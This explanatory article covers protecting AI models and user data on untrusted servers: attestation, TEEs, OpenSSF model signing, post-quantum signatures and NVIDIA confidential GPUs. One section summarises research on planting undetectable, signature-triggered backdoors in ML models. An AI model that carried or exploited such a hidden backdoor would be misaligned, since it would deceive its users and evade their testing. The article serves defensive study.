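# Cryptographic and hardware protections for AI systems

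## What has to be protected, and the basic tools

Cryptographic and hardware protections for AI systems are ways of running an AI model on a computer when the model's developer and users don't fully trust the computer's owner. They are meant to keep the model secret and its users' data private, and to let people check remotely which model produced an answer. Some are purely mathematical, such as encryption and digital signatures. Others depend on special circuits in a processor that isolate part of the machine so that even its operator cannot read what is inside. A security primitive is a basic building block of either kind that provides one defined security property.

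Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to read patient records and suggest diagnoses. A software company owns the model and runs it on a server rented from a cloud provider. The hospital sends a record over the internet, and the server runs the trained model on it (a step called inference) and sends back a suggestion. Neither the hospital nor the software company can see what the server is doing.

### What each party fears

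The model company worries most about its model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. The weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who copies those files has the model. An administrator at the cloud provider could copy them without the company noticing.

Someone at the provider or the model company could read the hospital's prompts (the inputs it sends to the model), which here are medical records. The hospital also has no direct way to check that the outputs it receives come from the model it expects. The provider could swap in a cheaper model, an intruder could alter the weights, or a program on the server could return an output that the model never produced.

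The provider lets strangers run code on its machines. *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a guide from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a three-way dilemma in which the infrastructure owner cannot assume that a customer's program is benign. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic, the provider also wants its own access restricted so that it can assure the other two parties that it cannot reach their weights and data.

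Four properties need protection. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can read something. Integrity means that nobody can change it without authority. Authenticity means that a file or message really comes from its supposed source. Availability means that the service works when the hospital needs it. A system can lose one of these and keep the others. For example, a thief who copies the weights breaks confidentiality but not integrity, and a provider can secretly substitute a smaller model without reading any records.

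### Who might attack

How much protection the hospital needs depends on whom it expects to face. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do. In this example the candidates are:

- An outsider, who has only a network connection to the server.
- A fellow tenant, who rents space on the same physical machine. Cloud providers divide one server into several virtual machines, simulated computers that each have their own operating system.
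- A malicious host. The host is the machine's operator together with the software it controls, including the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. On an ordinary server it can alter any customer's program and read its memory. A rogue employee would fit this description, and so would an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account.
- Someone with physical access, who can open the case and attach equipment to the wiring.

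The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, adds the processor's manufacturer and its suppliers to these, since they might obtain copies of the secret keys inside the hardware.

Published threat models disagree about physical access. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers, covers basic physical attacks, such as monitoring the connections between chips or plugging a device into a port. It excludes long or invasive attacks, such as probing a chip with an electron microscope. Three years later, ANSSI reports that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from what they promise. A hospital that had read only the consortium's paper would expect more protection than its processor's makers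 offer, and the provider, who owns the building, is best placed to exploit the difference.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and encryption

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, 384 bits for SHA-384. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share one. If the model company publishes the hash of its weights, the provider can hash the file it downloaded and compare the two. This check fails if an attacker can replace both the file and the published hash.

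A digital signature solves this problem. The model company generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign the weights, it hashes the file and computes a signature from the hash and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the file, but only the holder of the private key can make one. A valid signature therefore shows which key signed the file and that the file has not changed since, but it is not evidence that the model is any good.

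The hospital still has to know that the public key belongs to the model company and not to an impostor. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority, that a public key belongs to a named party. Another authority may certify the first one's key, and so on up a certificate chain, until the chain reaches a key that the hospital's software already holds. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues call such a stored key a trust anchor in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document of the internet standards body IETF. The broader term is root of trust, which means the component or key that everyone has to trust without checking, because all further checks depend on it. Some systems also record signatures in a transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but that nobody can secretly rewrite, so that misuse of a key leaves a trace.

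Signatures do not hide a message's contents, so connections that need secrecy use authenticated encryption, which requires a secret key held by both ends. The two ends can agree on a key at the start of the connection, as they do in TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages. The sender encrypts the message with the key and attaches a short tag that depends on both the key and the message. The receiver checks the tag and rejects the message if it does not match. Without the key, an attacker cannot read a patient record sent this way or change it unnoticed. An attacker could still resend an old message with its valid tag, so protocols add a counter or a fresh random number to catch repeats.

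All four tools assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, and part of that assumption weakened in late 2026. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and no effect on the US post-quantum standards, newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems to adopt those standards faster. Its priorities, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, include firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, which owners may find difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Unlike a website's algorithms,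 which can be changed with a software update, a root of trust fixed in a processor may have to last as long as the processor does.

The NSA recommends SHA-384 or SHA-512 for hashing, ML-DSA-87 for signatures and AES-256 for encryption, according to UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition*. In the same week, Anthropic disclosed mathematical results that raise theoretical questions about the family of methods behind ML-DSA, but an independent panel of cryptographers cited in iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* found that the attack falls far short of compromising the current standards.

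### Why encryption leaves data exposed during computation

Engineers distinguish data at rest on a disk, data in transit over a network and data in use by a processor. Authenticated encryption protects the first two well. The model company can store its encrypted weights on the provider's disks, and the hospital can encrypt each record before sending it.

The server then runs inference, which consists largely of multiplying the numbers that represent the record by the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that these operations need direct access to both in readable form and produce readable output. During the computation, the record, the weights and the suggested diagnosis therefore sit unencrypted in the memory of a computer that the provider controls. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it, and secret sharing splits data into random-looking parts among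 several parties. Both avoid this exposure through mathematics alone, while processor makers have taken a different approach.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region that hardware isolates so that the host cannot read or alter what runs inside it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's definition requires some assurance that outsiders cannot view or change data in use and cannot change the running code. Protecting data in use this way is called confidential computing.

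Memory chips are separate from the processor and shared by every program on the server, so data is encrypted there. According to ANSSI, the processor reads the encrypted data from memory, decrypts it with a key specific to the workload, works on the plain values inside the TEE, and encrypts the results before they go back to memory. The keys stay in the hardware, where no software can reach them, not even the operating system. Only hardware can enforce this, because whoever controls a lower layer of a computer can get around protections in the layers above it, and the host controls every layer of software beneath the customer's.

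Early TEEs of this kind, such as Intel's SGX, protected part of a single program. Developers had to split their software into trusted and untrusted parts, and SGX could not readily use specialised hardware such as graphics processors (GPUs). Newer TEEs, such as those built with Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). Existing applications run in a CVM without changes, and each CVM has its own encryption key. Large models do most of their arithmetic on GPUs, so the protected region must include them too, and NVIDIA now builds GPUs that can attest to their own state.

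CVMs are convenient, but they require the hospital to trust more software than SGX does. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. On an ordinary cloud server, it includes the processor, the host's operating system and hypervisor, and everything inside the customer's virtual machine. A CVM removes the host's software from that list but keeps a full guest operating system, whereas SGX needed only the protected half of one program. ANSSI adds that providers often supply some of the software inside the CVM, including the firmware that starts it, so host and customer are less clearly separated than the diagrams suggest.

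### Remote attestation, step by step

A TEE is of little use to the hospital unless the hospital can check remotely that the TEE exists and what is running in it. Remote attestation provides that evidence in a hardware-signed report of measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of the software or firmware loaded on a machine.

1. Measure. When the CVM starts, the hardware hashes the first software that the host loads into it. That software can then hash the next program before starting it, and so on up to the program that runs the model.
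2. Sign. The hospital's software sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The trusted hardware puts the challenge in a report with the measurements, the processor model and the firmware version, and signs the report with a key that never leaves the chip.
3. Send. The server returns the report. The host may carry it, since any alteration would invalidate the signature.
4. Compare. The hospital checks the signature and follows the certificate chain up to the manufacturer's root key. It confirms that the report contains its own challenge, which rules out a recording of an earlier one, and compares the measurements with the expected values for software it has approved.
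5. Decide. If everything matches the hospital's policy, it sends the record. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The report can also contain a public key whose private half exists only inside the TEE, and the hospital can encrypt the record with that key so that no other machine can open it. The model company does the same check before it releases the key that decrypts its weights. The software that starts a CVM is not secret, so anything confidential has to arrive after attestation succeeds.

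A hospital that doesn't want to keep lists of good firmware versions can have a separate verifier do the comparison. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to arrange this. In the passport model, the server gets a result from the verifier and shows it to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the hospital receives the raw evidence and forwards it to the verifier. Both models require the hospital to trust the verifier too.

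A matching measurement proves only that the software is what was expected. Someone still has to verify that this software does not leak patient records. For this, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting all parties audit the source code and making the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. A program written in good faith may also have bugs that attestation will not reveal.

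Sources disagree about how far the hospital can rely on these protections. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat TEEs as a basis for systems that can meet all three parties' requirements. ANSSI recommends CVMs as an extra layer of defence, but judges them too weak against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises anyone worried about such attacks to choose a provider they trust or use dedicated hardware in a controlled building. Part of its objection concerns attestation, because as of October 2025 it knew of no cloud offering in which customers could verify every step of a CVM's start-up.

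### Which tool addresses which fear

| Fear | Property | Tools | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights | Confidentiality | Authenticated encryption on disk and network; a TEE during inference; attestation before key release | Flaws in the processor or in the program that loads the model |
| Someone reads the patient records | Confidentiality | The same, with encryption that ends inside the TEE | The same, and whether the attested program keeps copies |
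| Someone swaps or alters the model | Integrity, authenticity | Hash, signature and certificate chain on the model file | Whether the server really loaded the file that was checked |
| The output is false | Integrity | A TEE with attestation; alternatively a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs | A genuine output can still be a wrong diagnosis |
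| A customer's program attacks the server | Integrity of the host | Ordinary virtual machine isolation | Flaws in the hypervisor |
| The service stops | Availability | None of these tools | The host can always switch the machine off |

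## Signing model files: the OpenSSF standard

A model usually changes hands several times before it runs. Its developer uploads it to a model hub, a model-sharing website such as Hugging Face or Kaggle, and someone else downloads it and installs it on a server. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) points out that nothing on such a hub indicates whether the uploaded model matches the one that training produced.

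OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a standard for attaching a digital signature to a model, so that whoever downloads it can check who published it and whether anyone has changed it since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of the signing tool on 4 April 2025. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work. In June the foundation published the signature format as a specification that other tools can implement.

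### From files to signature

A model is a folder of files. Besides the weights, which developers often split into pieces, it contains settings and a tokenizer, the component that converts text into numbers. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers the whole folder with one signature:

1. Hash every file. The tool computes a separate hash for each one, typically with SHA-256.
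2. Build a manifest. The tool lists each file's path next to its hash. It writes the list in a fixed form, so that the same files always give the same manifest.
3. Sign the manifest. The developer signs this short list instead of the weights themselves. Since the list contains every file's hash, the signature covers the whole model.
4. Package the result. The tool puts the manifest and the signature into a single file, called a Sigstore bundle, along with whatever a stranger needs to check them, such as a certificate chain. The bundle sits next to the model, whose own files stay as they were.
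5. Verify before loading. The user's software checks that the signature is valid and comes from a signer the user trusts. It then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest.

Software publishers have traditionally signed either one large package or each file separately. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why neither suits models. If the publisher signs one large package, a small edit to the settings means signing and distributing many gigabytes again. If the publisher signs each file separately, someone could combine validly signed files from different versions into a model that nobody released.

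Hashing very large models takes time. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that the time needed on an ordinary processor grows in proportion to the model's size, and that some models exceed a terabyte. It proposes hashing on the GPU and re-hashing only the parts of a model that have changed. Intel and Purdue University have since started an OpenSSF working group on this.

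### One changed byte

Suppose the model company publishes a three-file model on a hub, and an intruder changes one byte of the weights there before the hospital downloads them. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 9c41…e07b | 27fa…51d3 |
| config.json | 5be0…13ac | 5be0…13ac |
| tokenizer.json | d816…7f92 | d816…7f92 |

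The hashes of the weights differ, so verification fails. The intruder could write the new hash into the manifest, but then the company's signature would no longer match the manifest. If the intruder signed the altered manifest with another key, the signature would be valid but from the wrong signer, and the hospital's software would reject it as long as it was set to require the company's identity.

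The intruder could also replace the whole folder with an older version that the company once signed. Every check would pass, because a signature doesn't show whether a newer version exists. The hospital therefore has to specify the version it wants as well as the signer.

Red Hat shows a similar failure with a signed copy of one of IBM's Granite models. After someone deletes the settings file, the tool reports a signature mismatch.

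### Signing without a long-lived key

Anyone who steals a developer's private key can sign malicious models in the developer's name until somebody notices. Sigstore, an open-source project that runs a public signing service, reduces this risk by using each key only once, a method it calls keyless signing.

1. Log in. The signing tool creates a new key pair, and the developer logs in with an existing account, for example at GitHub. An automated training system can use an identity of its own.
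2. Get a certificate. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the login and issues a certificate that binds the new public key to the account. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate stays valid only long enough to sign one model.
3. Sign. The tool signs the manifest with the new private key and has no further use for it.
4. Record. The tool submits the signing event to Rekor, Sigstore's public transparency log. Rekor returns a signed timestamp and a proof that the log contains the entry, and the tool adds both to the bundle.

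By the time the hospital verifies the model, the certificate will have expired. This doesn't matter, because the timestamp shows that the signature was made during the short period when the certificate was valid. The hospital must specify which account it expects and which login provider vouches for that account. Otherwise, a stranger with a GitHub account could produce a signature that passes.

### How a hash tree proves that an entry is in the log

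Rekor, like Apple's public record of its AI server software, is designed to make it detectable if the log's operator removes entries. It stores its entries in a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. Rekor hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single root hash remains, which it signs.

Take a log with eight entries, whose hashes are h1 to h8. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, Rekor supplies three other hashes: h4, h12 (which combines entries 1 and 2) and h5678 (which combines entries 5 to 8). Writing H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two values end to end, the hospital computes:

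- h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
- h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34)
- root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)

If the result equals the signed root, entry 3 is in the log. Faking the proof would require finding two different inputs with the same hash. The proof stays short because doubling the log adds only one hash. For a log with n entries, the proof needs about log₂ n hashes, so a billion entries need about 30, which is just under a kilobyte with SHA-256.

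Changing or deleting an old entry would change the root. Anyone who has kept an earlier root can ask for a similar proof that the current tree still contains everything the old one did. But the operator could show one tree to a victim and another to everyone else, so people have to compare the roots they see.

The hospital can check the proof in the bundle without contacting Rekor, which is useful because log servers aren't permanent. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announces that the project will eventually shut down its 2025 log server after deploying a successor.

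### Compared with ordinary keys and certificates

OMS lets developers sign models with Sigstore's service, a bare key pair, or a certificate from an authority of their choice. The manifest and bundle look much the same in each case.

| | Bare key pair | Certificate from an authority | Sigstore login |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signer must protect | The private key | The private key | The login account |
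| How users recognise the signer | They already have the public key | Through the certificate chain | By the account named in the certificate |
| Whom users must trust | Whoever gave them the key | The authority | The login provider, Fulcio and Rekor |
| Public record of each signature | None | None required | An entry in the log |

Sigstore recommends its own method as the default, but its public log reveals which accounts sign a company's models and when. According to OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026), versions 1.1.0 and 1.1.1 of the tool added support for private Sigstore servers and for PKCS #11, a standard interface to devices that keep private keys in protected hardware.

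NVIDIA, the best-documented adopter, has users verify its models with an ordinary certificate. Following the instructions in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, users download that certificate from the same catalogue as the model. An intruder who controlled the catalogue could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. It is safer to get the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and keep it.

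### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and describes NGC as the first major model hub to offer signatures. OpenSSF lists IBM and Cohere as later adopters. Red Hat offers model signing to its customers as a technology preview, according to its *Release Notes*. The tool's October 2025 release still carries the label "alpha" on its package page, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025).

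OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which a developer uploads a model to Google's Kaggle as usual and the hub automatically signs it in the developer's name.

Nobody appears to have published a count of signed public models. The share is probably small, since OpenSSF was still planning integration with more hubs in early 2026.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives the fullest guidance. It recommends OMS over several older formats, but one of its editors also leads the OMS project, so the endorsement is not independent. CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends, since an insider could alter it before publication. Users should verify the signature after downloading the model and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. Anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise changes a model should sign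 the new version.

CoSAI sets out three levels of maturity. At the first, an organisation signs each model as a single object. At the second, it also links each model's signature to those of the models it derives from. At the third, it adds detailed records of how it made each model, and software can check these records against the organisation's rules.

CoSAI overstates some benefits of signing. It says signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model. That is true when the developer signs the model and the user verifies the signature, but in Kaggle's prototype the hub both vouches for the developer's identity and makes the signature, so an intruder who controls the hub could sign as any developer. The log would record the forgery, but someone would have to notice it. CoSAI also says signing makes developers immune to claims of negligence, but a developer can sign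 a carelessly trained model.

### Backdoors behind a valid signature

A dishonest developer can train a model to misbehave, then sign and publish it, and testing may not reveal the problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a malicious trainer can give a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) a hidden backdoor. With a secret key, the trainer can change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly.

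Their most general construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The trainer adds a component that checks whether part of the input encodes a valid signature on the rest, and changes the model's answer if it does. Without the private key, finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the unaltered one is as hard as forging a signature. The proof assumes that the signature scheme is unforgeable and that testers can only submit inputs and read outputs. Someone who examined the weights might find the extra component.

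For certain simple models, even a person with the weights and the training data provably cannot efficiently tell whether there is a backdoor. These models use randomly chosen values in one layer, and the malicious trainer picks values that look random but contain a hidden pattern. For models built on random Fourier features, the proof assumes that a problem on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard to solve. For small neural networks, it assumes that finding a faint pattern in random data is hard.

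The theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety from input-output tests alone, but it does not establish that a large language model can hide a backdoor from someone who inspects its weights. A hospital that uses a signed model therefore relies on the developer's honesty, since the signature only identifies the developer.

### File formats, stolen accounts and missing records

Developers have often stored weights in pickle, a Python format that can run arbitrary code when a program opens the file, so a malicious file can compromise a computer before the model produces any output. Signing does not make such a file safe, because a malicious signer can sign one too. The usual remedy is safetensors, a Hugging Face format that holds only data. Hugging Face made it the default in 2023, but *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on the site, found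 that only 6.6% of those released with weights used it. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule that users can enforce alongside the signature check. HiddenLayer, which has a commercial interest in the matter, argues for several layers of verification.

Keyless signing also makes the login account a target. An attacker who takes over a developer's account can obtain a genuine certificate and sign a malicious model, and the user's software cannot detect the misuse. OpenSSF proposes that companies watch the log for signatures they did not make. This detects the theft but doesn't prevent it, and users may load the model before anyone warns them. OpenSSF also wants hubs to restrict which accounts may sign on behalf of an organisation.

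A plain OMS signature does not show what data went into a model, either. In *Position*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) count training on restricted or deliberately corrupted data among the supply-chain risks of open models, and explore how developers could use Sigstore to prove properties of their datasets. Other proposals rely on provenance records, which are signed statements about how a developer made a model. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal on the tool's GitHub page, ralphbean notes that three kinds of record could share one format: the model signature, a description of how the developer built the model, and a list of its components and training datasets. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF and not an adopted standard, goes further and proposes an unbroken chain of signed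 records from the training data to each output.

Provenance records are only claims. CoSAI's approach lets users decide whose claims to believe and withdraw trust from anyone caught lying. The records would help investigators trace a biased model back to a bad dataset. They wouldn't expose the backdoors that Goldwasser and her colleagues hid in random values, because a model with such a backdoor could still have a complete and truthful list of training data.

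When users quantize a model, they store each weight with fewer bits to save memory. This also produces new files that the original signature doesn't cover. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a verifiability gap. Under CoSAI's guidance, whoever quantizes the model signs the result, so the hospital has to trust that party as well as the original developer.

Finally, OMS checks files on a disk, so it cannot detect changes to the weights after loading, such as bits that an attacker flips in GPU memory. On a rented server, the host could also skip the check, unless the program that performs it runs inside a TEE and the hospital confirms this through remote attestation.

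### Signatures that must hold for years

A hospital may use the same model for a long time and need to verify it again whenever it moves to a new server. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) warns that software signed today might stay in use for 20 years, but its signature may become untrustworthy within 10. Sigstore signs by default with ECDSA, and an attacker with a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out private keys from public ones and forge signatures. Sigstore explains that the log's hash tree would survive because quantum computers do not definitively break hash functions.

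A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI, published on 5 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), adds to the pressure to switch. The companies write that the weaknesses they found are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They name no affected algorithm, so readers cannot conclude from the statement that ECDSA or any other particular scheme is broken. The companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They are withholding their methods and adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

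According to the statement, the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematical principles that don't have these weaknesses. The statement also says the findings are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the ML-DSA signature standard. Asianet Newsable's *NSA Accelerates Move to Post Quantum Encryption for Critical Systems* reports that those papers did lower Anthropic's long-term confidence in the structured lattices that ML-DSA uses, but that the company still ranks the standard among the strongest available.

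The main practical obstacle is size. Conner (2026), in *Quantum Proofing Sigstore*, gives about 72 bytes for an ECDSA signature and 4,627 for ML-DSA-87, the version that the NSA recommends. Next to a 20-gigabyte file of weights, the difference is negligible. It matters more for Sigstore's log, which also holds records for large collections of ordinary software. Conner compares three ways to adapt the service:

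| Design | Bundle size (now about 6.5 KB) | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The log adds ML-DSA signatures to its timestamps and roots | 16.9 KB | A quantum attacker can still forge certificates, though the log would reveal it |
| Every certificate also carries an ML-DSA signature | 43.6 KB | Certificates grow about tenfold |
| One ML-DSA signature covers a whole batch of certificates, arranged in a hash tree | 15.1 KB | Existing software cannot read the new certificates, and signers wait for a batch to fill |

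None of these designs changes the signature on the model itself, so the developer must also choose a post-quantum key. Conner leaves open which design Sigstore should adopt. Blauzvern's *Simplicity through Transparency* presents a more radical plan to rebuild the service around the log and shrink the data needed for verification to little more than a signed root.

Developers could instead use SLH-DSA, a standard based on hash functions rather than lattices. Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms* lists a version with 7,856-byte signatures that takes 14,000 times as long to sign as the smallest version of ML-DSA. Sigstore (2025) chose ML-DSA for its smaller signatures. That makes sense for a busy log, but a developer who signs one model a month could easily tolerate SLH-DSA's larger signatures and slower signing.

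Smaller post-quantum signatures are in development, but Cloudflare expects them to arrive too late for the first migration. Researchers also need time to test their security. HAWK, a candidate with signatures of only 555 bytes, was still in the US standards competition in mid-2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that was found with an AI model. The attack significantly weakens HAWK but affected no production system.

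Supporting several algorithms is risky if the file determines which one the verifier uses, because an attacker will pick the weakest. Trail of Bits therefore helped Sigstore define a fixed list of approved combinations, and the verifier's settings determine which one is used. When a bundle has both an old ECDSA signature and a new ML-DSA signature, the verifier has to require both to be valid. Otherwise, an attacker could remove the ML-DSA signature and forge the ECDSA one.

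Models already in use will need new signatures too. Their SHA-256 hashes remain sound, so a developer can sign the same manifest again with a post-quantum key. The developer has to do this while users can still trust the old signature to identify the genuine files.

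## Nvidia's confidential GPUs: how they work and what they cost

A signature check protects a model only until the server loads it. After that, a large model's weights sit in GPU memory. A CVM alone doesn't cover the GPU, so the host can read that memory and change the GPU's settings.

NVIDIA's confidential computing extends the protected region to the GPU. The Hopper-generation H100 became the first GPU to support it in July 2023, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. The newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, also supports it, and Apple uses Blackwell GPUs for part of its private AI service. Applications can run in this mode without changes.

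NVIDIA has published only an outline of the design. The most detailed public account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, which Gu, Valdez and other researchers at IBM and Ohio State University presented at the machine-learning conference MLSys in 2026. They reconstructed the system from NVIDIA's patents and open-source drivers, and by intercepting an H100's traffic.

### A prompt's path to the GPU and back

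The GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory, and the CVM cannot write directly into the GPU's protected memory. They exchange encrypted data through a staging buffer, a piece of ordinary memory that the host can also reach.

1. Agree on keys. NVIDIA's driver inside the CVM and a control processor on the GPU carry out a handshake, much as two computers do in TLS, and arrive at a shared secret. From it they derive 44 session keys on an H100, with separate keys for different directions and purposes.
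2. Receive the prompt. The hospital's record arrives encrypted. The serving program decrypts it inside the CVM and converts it into tokens, the numbered pieces of text that a language model works with.
3. Stage it. NVIDIA's software encrypts the tokens with a session key and puts the result in the staging buffer.
4. Copy it in. A circuit on the GPU called a copy engine fetches the encrypted tokens over PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU. It checks that nobody has changed them, decrypts them and writes them to the compute protected region, the part of GPU memory that the host cannot read.
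5. Compute. The GPU runs the model on the tokens. Once its computing cores have used the protected region, the hardware stops them from touching any memory outside it.
6. Return the result. The copy engine encrypts each output token with another key and writes it to the staging buffer. NVIDIA's software decrypts it inside the CVM, which encrypts the finished answer for the hospital.

The weights follow the same route to the GPU when the model loads. Message counters prevent replays.

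The record is therefore in plaintext in two places, the CVM and the GPU's protected region. A firewall keeps the host out of that region, but the GPU, unlike the processor, does not encrypt what it sends to its memory chips, so the weights and the record are stored there unencrypted. These chips share a package with the GPU, which makes them much harder to tap than an ordinary memory module, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package.

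### How the GPU proves what it is

Encrypting traffic to and from the GPU is pointless if the GPU is running altered firmware. NVIDIA's first defence against this is secure boot, in which each component checks the signature on the next one's firmware before starting it. The chain begins with code fixed in the GPU and, on some boards, a separate security chip. It ends with the control processor and a security processor. The driver loads some of this firmware from memory that the host can alter, but the GPU won't run it if the signature doesn't match.

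NVIDIA fuses a unique private key into each chip during manufacturing. At start-up, the GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports.

Five certificates connect the attestation key to NVIDIA. The attestation certificate covers the attestation key, and the GPU signs that certificate with the fused key. The device identity certificate covers the fused key. The other three, in ascending order, are a provisioner certificate, a certificate for the GPU model and NVIDIA's root certificate.

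A verifier, usually a program inside the CVM, uses the chain as follows:

1. It gets the first two certificates from the GPU and the other three from the driver.
2. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver. It then checks every signature and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It sends the GPU a challenge and receives a signed report with 64 measurement records.
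4. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of reference values for them.
5. It compares the measurements with the lists. If they all match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state and start work.

Attestation takes little time. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) attested a confidential virtual machine and an H200 GPU together in 1.16 seconds on average. They ran the verifier on the same machine and skipped a few checks that their pre-production system did not support, so a remote verifier, such as a hospital's, would need somewhat longer. NVIDIA says a server normally performs attestation only once, at start-up.

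NVIDIA makes the chip, signs the firmware and decides which measurements count as good, so the hospital has to trust the company at every step. The attestation report also does not tie the GPU to a particular CVM, so TEE.fail was able to use a genuine report from another machine.

### What the host can still see

Gu and colleagues tested the boundary from the position of a malicious host. They assigned one H100 to a confidential VM, added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, and inspected the shared memory from the hypervisor.

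The researchers first examined the GPU's control registers, the small storage cells that software uses to configure a device. Their program read all of the roughly 4.2 million register positions visible over PCIe. With confidential mode off, 7.94% returned a value and most of the others returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned a value. NVIDIA doesn't document what these registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether they reveal anything useful. The researchers ask NVIDIA to explain why each one has to remain visible.

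They then followed data along six paths between the CVM and the GPU:

| Path | What the host could see or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | The commands are encrypted, but their sequence numbers, sizes and queue positions are readable. The host can alter the queue positions. |
| Memory transfers through the control processor | The data is encrypted, but large transfers take visibly longer than small ones. |
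| Reports of memory errors | The reports are encrypted. A visible pointer shows when a new one arrives, which the researchers consider a low risk. |
| Unified virtual memory, which gives processor and GPU a shared set of addresses | The set-up queue is exposed, but the GPU rejects commands without a valid signature. |
| Erasing freed GPU memory | The erase commands are signed but readable. The host can tamper with the signal that reports completion. |
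| CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs | Unknown, because the relevant code is closed. |

The plaintext command metadata is the most serious of these findings. By watching it, the host can track the driver's requests to the GPU and sometimes infer the type of command. By changing the queue positions, the host might also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands that the host cannot read. The researchers present this as a partial loss of integrity. They did not use it to extract a prompt or any weights.

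The gap in the last row matters more for the hospital, because prompts and weights travel through CUDA. The researchers saw CUDA request the expected session keys and call encryption functions, and inferred that it encrypts user data as described above, but they could not follow the data itself.

They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but their paper doesn't include a response from the company. They noticed that newer drivers use separate keys for erasing memory, one of which has no function yet. They suggest that NVIDIA may plan to encrypt the erase commands with it. They tested only the H100, so some of the leaks may be absent on Blackwell.

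### Where the time goes

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic, which works on plaintext. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured large matrix multiplications on a B300 at 99.8% of their normal speed. The delays come from moving data between the processor and a GPU or between two GPUs.

Asad and Grunseid (2026) give the most detailed breakdown in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran each model twice on a server with eight B200s, changing only whether confidential mode was on. In well-configured systems, throughput (tokens generated per second) fell by 1 to 3%. With stock software it fell by 30 to 40%, and training took 10 to 13% longer.

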